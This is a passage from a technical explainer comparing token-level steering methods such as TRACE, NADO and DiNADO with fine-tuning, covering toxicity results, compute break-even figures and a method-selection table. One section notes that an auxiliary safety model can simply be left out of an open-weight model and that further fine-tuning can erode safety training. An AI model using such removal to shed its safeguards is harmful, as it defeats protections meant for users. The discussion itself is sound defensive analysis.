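Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Quark is a related method. Weng and colleagues also copied the figures for GeDi, PPLM, FUDGE, MuCoLa and a model fine-tuned on non-toxic text. The online classifier has apparently changed, so the copied toxicity scores aren't comparable with the new ones. In the full results, PPLM looks more toxic (0.520) than no steering (0.385). Compared with the unsteered score from when each was tested, DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic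 continuation by a factor of 4, and TRACE cut it by a factor of 10.

That leaves TRACE and DPO, which reduced toxicity about equally. DPO's continuations were less varied, with an entropy of 39.5, compared with 52.5 for TRACE and 52.1 for the unsteered model. Removing toxicity doesn't require such a loss, so DPO must have changed much else too. If every prompt carried the same risk, only 1.2% of the unsteered continuations would be toxic, and discarding them would barely change the entropy. A setting that kept the model closer to the original might have preserved more variety, but Weng and colleagues report only one setting.

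They interpret DPO's low perplexity as a sign of repetitive or unnatural text. Their own test on the newer Gemma-2B only partly supports this. GPT-4o-mini rated sets of 25 continuations from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Unsteered Gemma-2B | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 4.39 | 4.65 | 4.69 |
| Fluency | 3.76 | 3.94 | 3.72 |
| Diversity | 2.93 | 2.86 | 2.94 |

The judge rated DPO's text as more fluent than the unsteered model's and only slightly less diverse. A developer who needs one good reply per request might reasonably prefer DPO, but one who samples many replies, for example to choose among them, has more reason to preserve variety.

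TRACE has a small advantage in this comparison because the same online service scored both the texts used to fit its token weights and the test outputs. GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings don't have this problem, and they are about the same for both methods.

### What a small auxiliary model can't supply

Toxicity is an easy case for steering because the base model already writes mostly harmless text. Lu and colleagues tried a harder case in the warm-up test described earlier, where they trained the auxiliary model for CommonGen without fine-tuning the base model. The table gives BLEU on the development set. "Normalised" means the next-token scores have a fixed scale, as in DiNADO.

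| System | GPT-2 Large | T5 Large | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 27.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 |
| Small model alone | 17.4 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| Frozen large model + small normalised model | 17.2 | 20.5 | 33.8 |
| Frozen large model + normalised added layers | 16.4 | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| Large model with low-rank weight changes | 28.9 | 30.7 | 34.7 |

In the GPT-2 and T5 columns, "alone" means fine-tuned on the task. In the Flan-T5 column, it means instructed to do the task, without fine-tuning.

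For GPT-2, the frozen large model and its small auxiliary model together did no better than the fine-tuned small model alone. The large model had never learned the task, so the auxiliary model had to supply nearly everything with only a small model's capacity. In principle, multiplying a model's probabilities by the right scores can produce any distribution over the outputs it doesn't rule out. But when that distribution is far from the model's own, computing the scores is about as hard as the task itself.

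Flan-T5 could already follow the instruction. Steering it with the small scorer raised coverage from 95.8% to 96.2% and slightly lowered BLEU. Steering with added layers did worse than no steering, with or without normalisation, so a poor auxiliary model can worsen the output of a good base model.

This result comes from the warm-up alone, and NADO's main training would probably improve the steered systems. Even so, it explains why the usual recipe fine-tunes GPT-2 on the task before freezing its weights for steering. Steering with that recipe therefore still requires a round of fine-tuning.

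### DiNADO-Merge

The last row of the table comes from DiNADO-Merge, which uses the NADO objective to train the language model itself. It uses LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 change has 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

NADO trains a scorer and derives the steered distribution from it. DiNADO-Merge reverses this. The changed model's next-token distribution q serves as the steered distribution, and the training program calculates the scores from it:

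1. Divide q by the original model's distribution p for every token.
2. Rescale the ratios so that the largest is 1. This gives the relative scores r.
3. Multiply r by a learned number β between 0 and 1 to get R for each token.
4. Apply the usual NADO loss to R.

In the two-token example, p is 0.8 and 0.2, and the correct q is 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios q/p are 0.5 and 3, and dividing both by 3 gives r values of 1/6 and 1. Multiplying these by β = 0.6 gives scores of 0.1 and 0.6, which are the true success probabilities.

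After training, the developer discards β and the original model because decoding uses only q. Generation then takes no more compute than it did without steering. The base model is no longer frozen, although the developer can keep the low-rank change in a separate file and unload it.

During the warm-up, DiNADO-Merge is identical to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, so the 28.9 in the table shows only that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on this task. After the main training on CommonGen, DiNADO-Merge reached 98.5% coverage and a BLEU of 34.3, which includes a final reranking of outputs. Without reranking, BLEU was 32.3 for DiNADO-Merge, 31.6 for DiNADO-Soft with a separate small model, and 32.5 for GeLaTo.

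In formal translation, LoRA with the NADO objective reached 21.4 BLEU and a formality score of 0.59, and training all the weights reached 21.6 and 0.60. DiNADO-Soft, which uses a separate small model, reached 21.1 and 0.59. So a small auxiliary model achieves most of what changing the weights does, once the base model can do the task.

### Comparisons on newer models

The 2026 results for assistants favour fine-tuning when both helpfulness and safety matter. Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. On Llama, Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes by reinforcement learning with separate reward and harm models, achieved the best balance. The reward model used as judge rated best-of-N with their calibrated score as more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler fine-tuning method, and about as safe. Token-level steering lost too much helpfulness.

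The reward and cost models used to score the replies come from the same project as Safe-RLHF, which could have biased the scores in its favour. But GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first, though it separated helpfulness from safety less clearly. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73 across systems, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models.

Chittepu and colleagues also found a limit to selection. They set progressively lower caps on average harm and calculated the penalty λ that best-of-20 needed to meet each one.

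| Cap on average cost | Required penalty λ |
|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.07 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 |
| −5.0 | Impossible |

At λ = 17.4, selection depends almost entirely on safety. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the model's 20 samples don't contain safe enough replies. Drawing more samples would improve safety somewhat, and fine-tuning can improve it further by making such replies common.

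Hu and colleagues report a more favourable result for steering. They took Qwen3 models that had not been post-trained (fine-tuned into assistants) and steered 20–40% of the tokens. The steered models matched or beat the official Instruct versions on most benchmarks. They also got good results using auxiliary models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to steer language models with 8 to 14 billion.

The comparison depends on the judge, which belongs to the same series as the reward model that supplied the auxiliary models' training scores. The Instruct models were not trained on such scores. The result therefore shows that steering can greatly increase this kind of reward, but not that it can replace post-training. With Llama-3, the steered models matched the Instruct versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to the base models' poor fluency, and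 the capacity test on GPT-2 is consistent with that explanation.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the base model has 7 billion parameters, the auxiliary model has 0.5 billion, and training uses 50 million tokens. By the usual approximation, running a model takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and training it takes 6.

- Full fine-tuning takes 6 × 7 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.
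- Sampling the training texts from the base model takes 2 × 7 billion × 50 million = 7 × 10¹⁷.
- Training the auxiliary model takes 6 × 0.5 billion × 50 million = 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

Steering therefore requires 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations in advance, 1.25 × 10¹⁸ fewer than fine-tuning. But the auxiliary model adds 2 × 0.5 billion = 10⁹ operations to every generated token, which uses up the saving after 1.25 billion tokens. That is 2.5 million replies of 500 tokens, or 25 days for a service that generates 100,000 replies a day.

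The calculation assumes that one pass of the auxiliary model scores the whole vocabulary, that fine-tuning uses existing texts, and that both methods go through the data once. It ignores the oracle, the extra work of attending to long contexts, and the prompts, which the auxiliary model must also read. Different assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Change to the example | Saving in training (operations) | Tokens until it is used up |
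|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1.25 billion |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, at about 4 operations per parameter | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.55 billion |
| Running the base model again to compute NADO's consistency penalty | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.55 billion |
| Sampling the fine-tuning texts from the base model too | 1.95 × 10¹⁸ | 1.95 billion |
| Ten passes through the data for both methods | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 18.8 billion |

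Steering may not save any computation compared with fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues steer every token, an auxiliary model as large as the base model scores ten candidates per step, which adds about ten times the base model's own computation. Training an auxiliary model of that size also takes about as much computation as fine-tuning the base model by the same method.

At this scale, the number of operations rarely determines which method to choose. On one data-centre graphics card performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the entire saving in the original example would be 52 minutes. Memory is often a bigger obstacle. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model, while running that model needs 14 GB and training the auxiliary model needs about 8 GB. LoRA removes most of this difference because it needs gradients and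 optimiser data only for the small added matrices.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. A graphics card that writes one text at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory. The auxiliary model here adds 1 GB to the base model's 14 GB, and reading that extra 1 GB would add about 7% to the time. The real delay can be longer, as it was in He and colleagues' measurements, because the auxiliary model's layers have to run one after another, however small they are. A second card can run the auxiliary model in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. For the same reasons, sampling the training texts takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations.

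A developer can also start with steering and switch to fine-tuning once traffic passes the break-even point. The steered model's accepted outputs can then be used to train the base model. If the developer weights these texts as in step 2, this corresponds to one round of distributional policy gradients with the steered model as the proposal.

### Forgetting, swapping and combining attributes

Because the base model is frozen, turning off the auxiliary model restores its original behaviour exactly, and the same deployed copy can serve steered and unsteered requests side by side. This advantage over fine-tuning is limited, because a developer who fine-tunes can keep the original weights, and a server can apply a LoRA update to only some requests. While steering is on, it can also hurt performance on unrelated tasks, just as fine-tuning can.

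Fine-tuning also doesn't have to cause much forgetting. Its ideal result is q* or a softer version of it, which stays as close to the base model as the attribute allows. But actual training can end up far from that ideal, as it did when it produced repeated sentences in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment and reduced entropy in the DPO test.

TRACE is clearly faster at switching to new attributes. For GPT-2 Large, Weng and colleagues took about 18 hours to sample texts and 2 hours to fit the hidden Markov model on one A6000 graphics card. Each new attribute then took between 3 and 10 seconds. They cite about 5 hours for training GeDi and 16 for fine-tuning on non-toxic text. On those figures, TRACE takes less total time than GeDi from about the fourth attribute onward, though the hardware differed.

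TRACE can also combine attributes without further training. Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards text that was non-toxic, political or both:

| Steering | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.17 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 2.6% | 0.17 | 27.3 |
| Political | 24.4% | 0.33 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.34 | 29.7 |

Each attribute responded to steering almost as if the other were absent. The pair was fairly easy to combine because the two were not strongly opposed in the test data.

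Combining neural scorers is riskier because multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong value. Suppose half the continuations of a prefix are formal and half contain "please". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25, but the correct value is 0.5 if the formal continuations are exactly the ones with "please", and 0 if the two groups don't overlap. TRACE avoids this error within its own model because it multiplies the token weights before averaging over all continuations. It still relies on its simple word-by-word classifier and on the hidden Markov model.

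With fine-tuning, the reliable way to combine attributes is to train on the combination. Adding two separately trained weight changes may work, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will.

### Access and removability

Most leading commercial models return few token probabilities or none, which rules out token-level steering. Developers who use them can write a better prompt, select among several outputs or, if the provider offers it, pay for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs needs only the texts and corresponds to the first round of distributional policy gradients. Later rounds need the base model's probability for each complete text, which these services don't supply.

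Hardware is usually the constraint on fine-tuning a model with downloadable weights. A developer might be able to run a 70-billion-parameter model but not fine-tune it, even with LoRA. The same auxiliary model can sometimes work with several base models, so an update to the base model doesn't always require retraining the auxiliary model. Hu and colleagues used one auxiliary model for both the original and the Instruct version of each base model.

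An auxiliary model is easy to remove, which is useful to the operator of a hosted service. If a toxicity scorer starts suppressing harmless mentions of minorities, the operator can weaken it or turn it off within minutes. Users can't make these changes because they don't control the decoder.

An auxiliary model doesn't protect against misuse of a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the base model without it, which takes no skill or computing power. Safety fine-tuning is harder to remove, because that requires more training, but it isn't permanent. A 2024 study, from which Hu and colleagues take their harmful requests, found that further fine-tuning can weaken an aligned model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. A developer who wants to release a steered model should at least put the steering into the weights, for example with DiNADO-Merge, and release only the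 merged version.

### Choosing a method

Prompting should come first, because the evidence that steering beats it is mostly old or flawed. In their test of character imitation, for example, Weng and colleagues scored the results with TRACE's own classifiers. The prompted model was GPT-2 Large, which was not trained to follow instructions, and the prompt contained no examples.

The next step is to measure how often the prompted model already succeeds, since this determines whether selection is practical. The table assumes the developer has done both.

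| Situation | What to use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt already gives enough accepted texts | The prompt alone | There is nothing to train or maintain |
| At least one text in five succeeds, and users can wait for a complete text | Rejection sampling or best-of-N | Fourteen draws give 96% compliance at R = 0.2 |
| The service hides token probabilities, and success is rare | The provider's fine-tuning, if available | Token-level steering isn't possible, and selection takes too many draws |
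| Every required word must appear | GeLaTo | It guarantees the words within the maximum length |
| Attributes change often and show in individual words | TRACE | A new attribute takes seconds |
| The base model does the task well but rarely shows the attribute, and traffic is modest | A prefix scorer such as DiNADO-Soft | It needs less memory to train and is easy to remove |
| The base model can't do the task | LoRA or full fine-tuning | A small auxiliary model can't supply the missing ability |
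| One stable attribute and heavy traffic | LoRA, possibly with DiNADO-Merge | There is no extra cost per token |
| Helpfulness and safety both matter, and reward models are available | Best-of-N first, then KL-regularised reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning gave the best balance in Chittepu and colleagues' tests |
| The weights will be public, and the attribute is a safety property | Fine-tuning, together with other safeguards | Anyone can leave out an auxiliary model |
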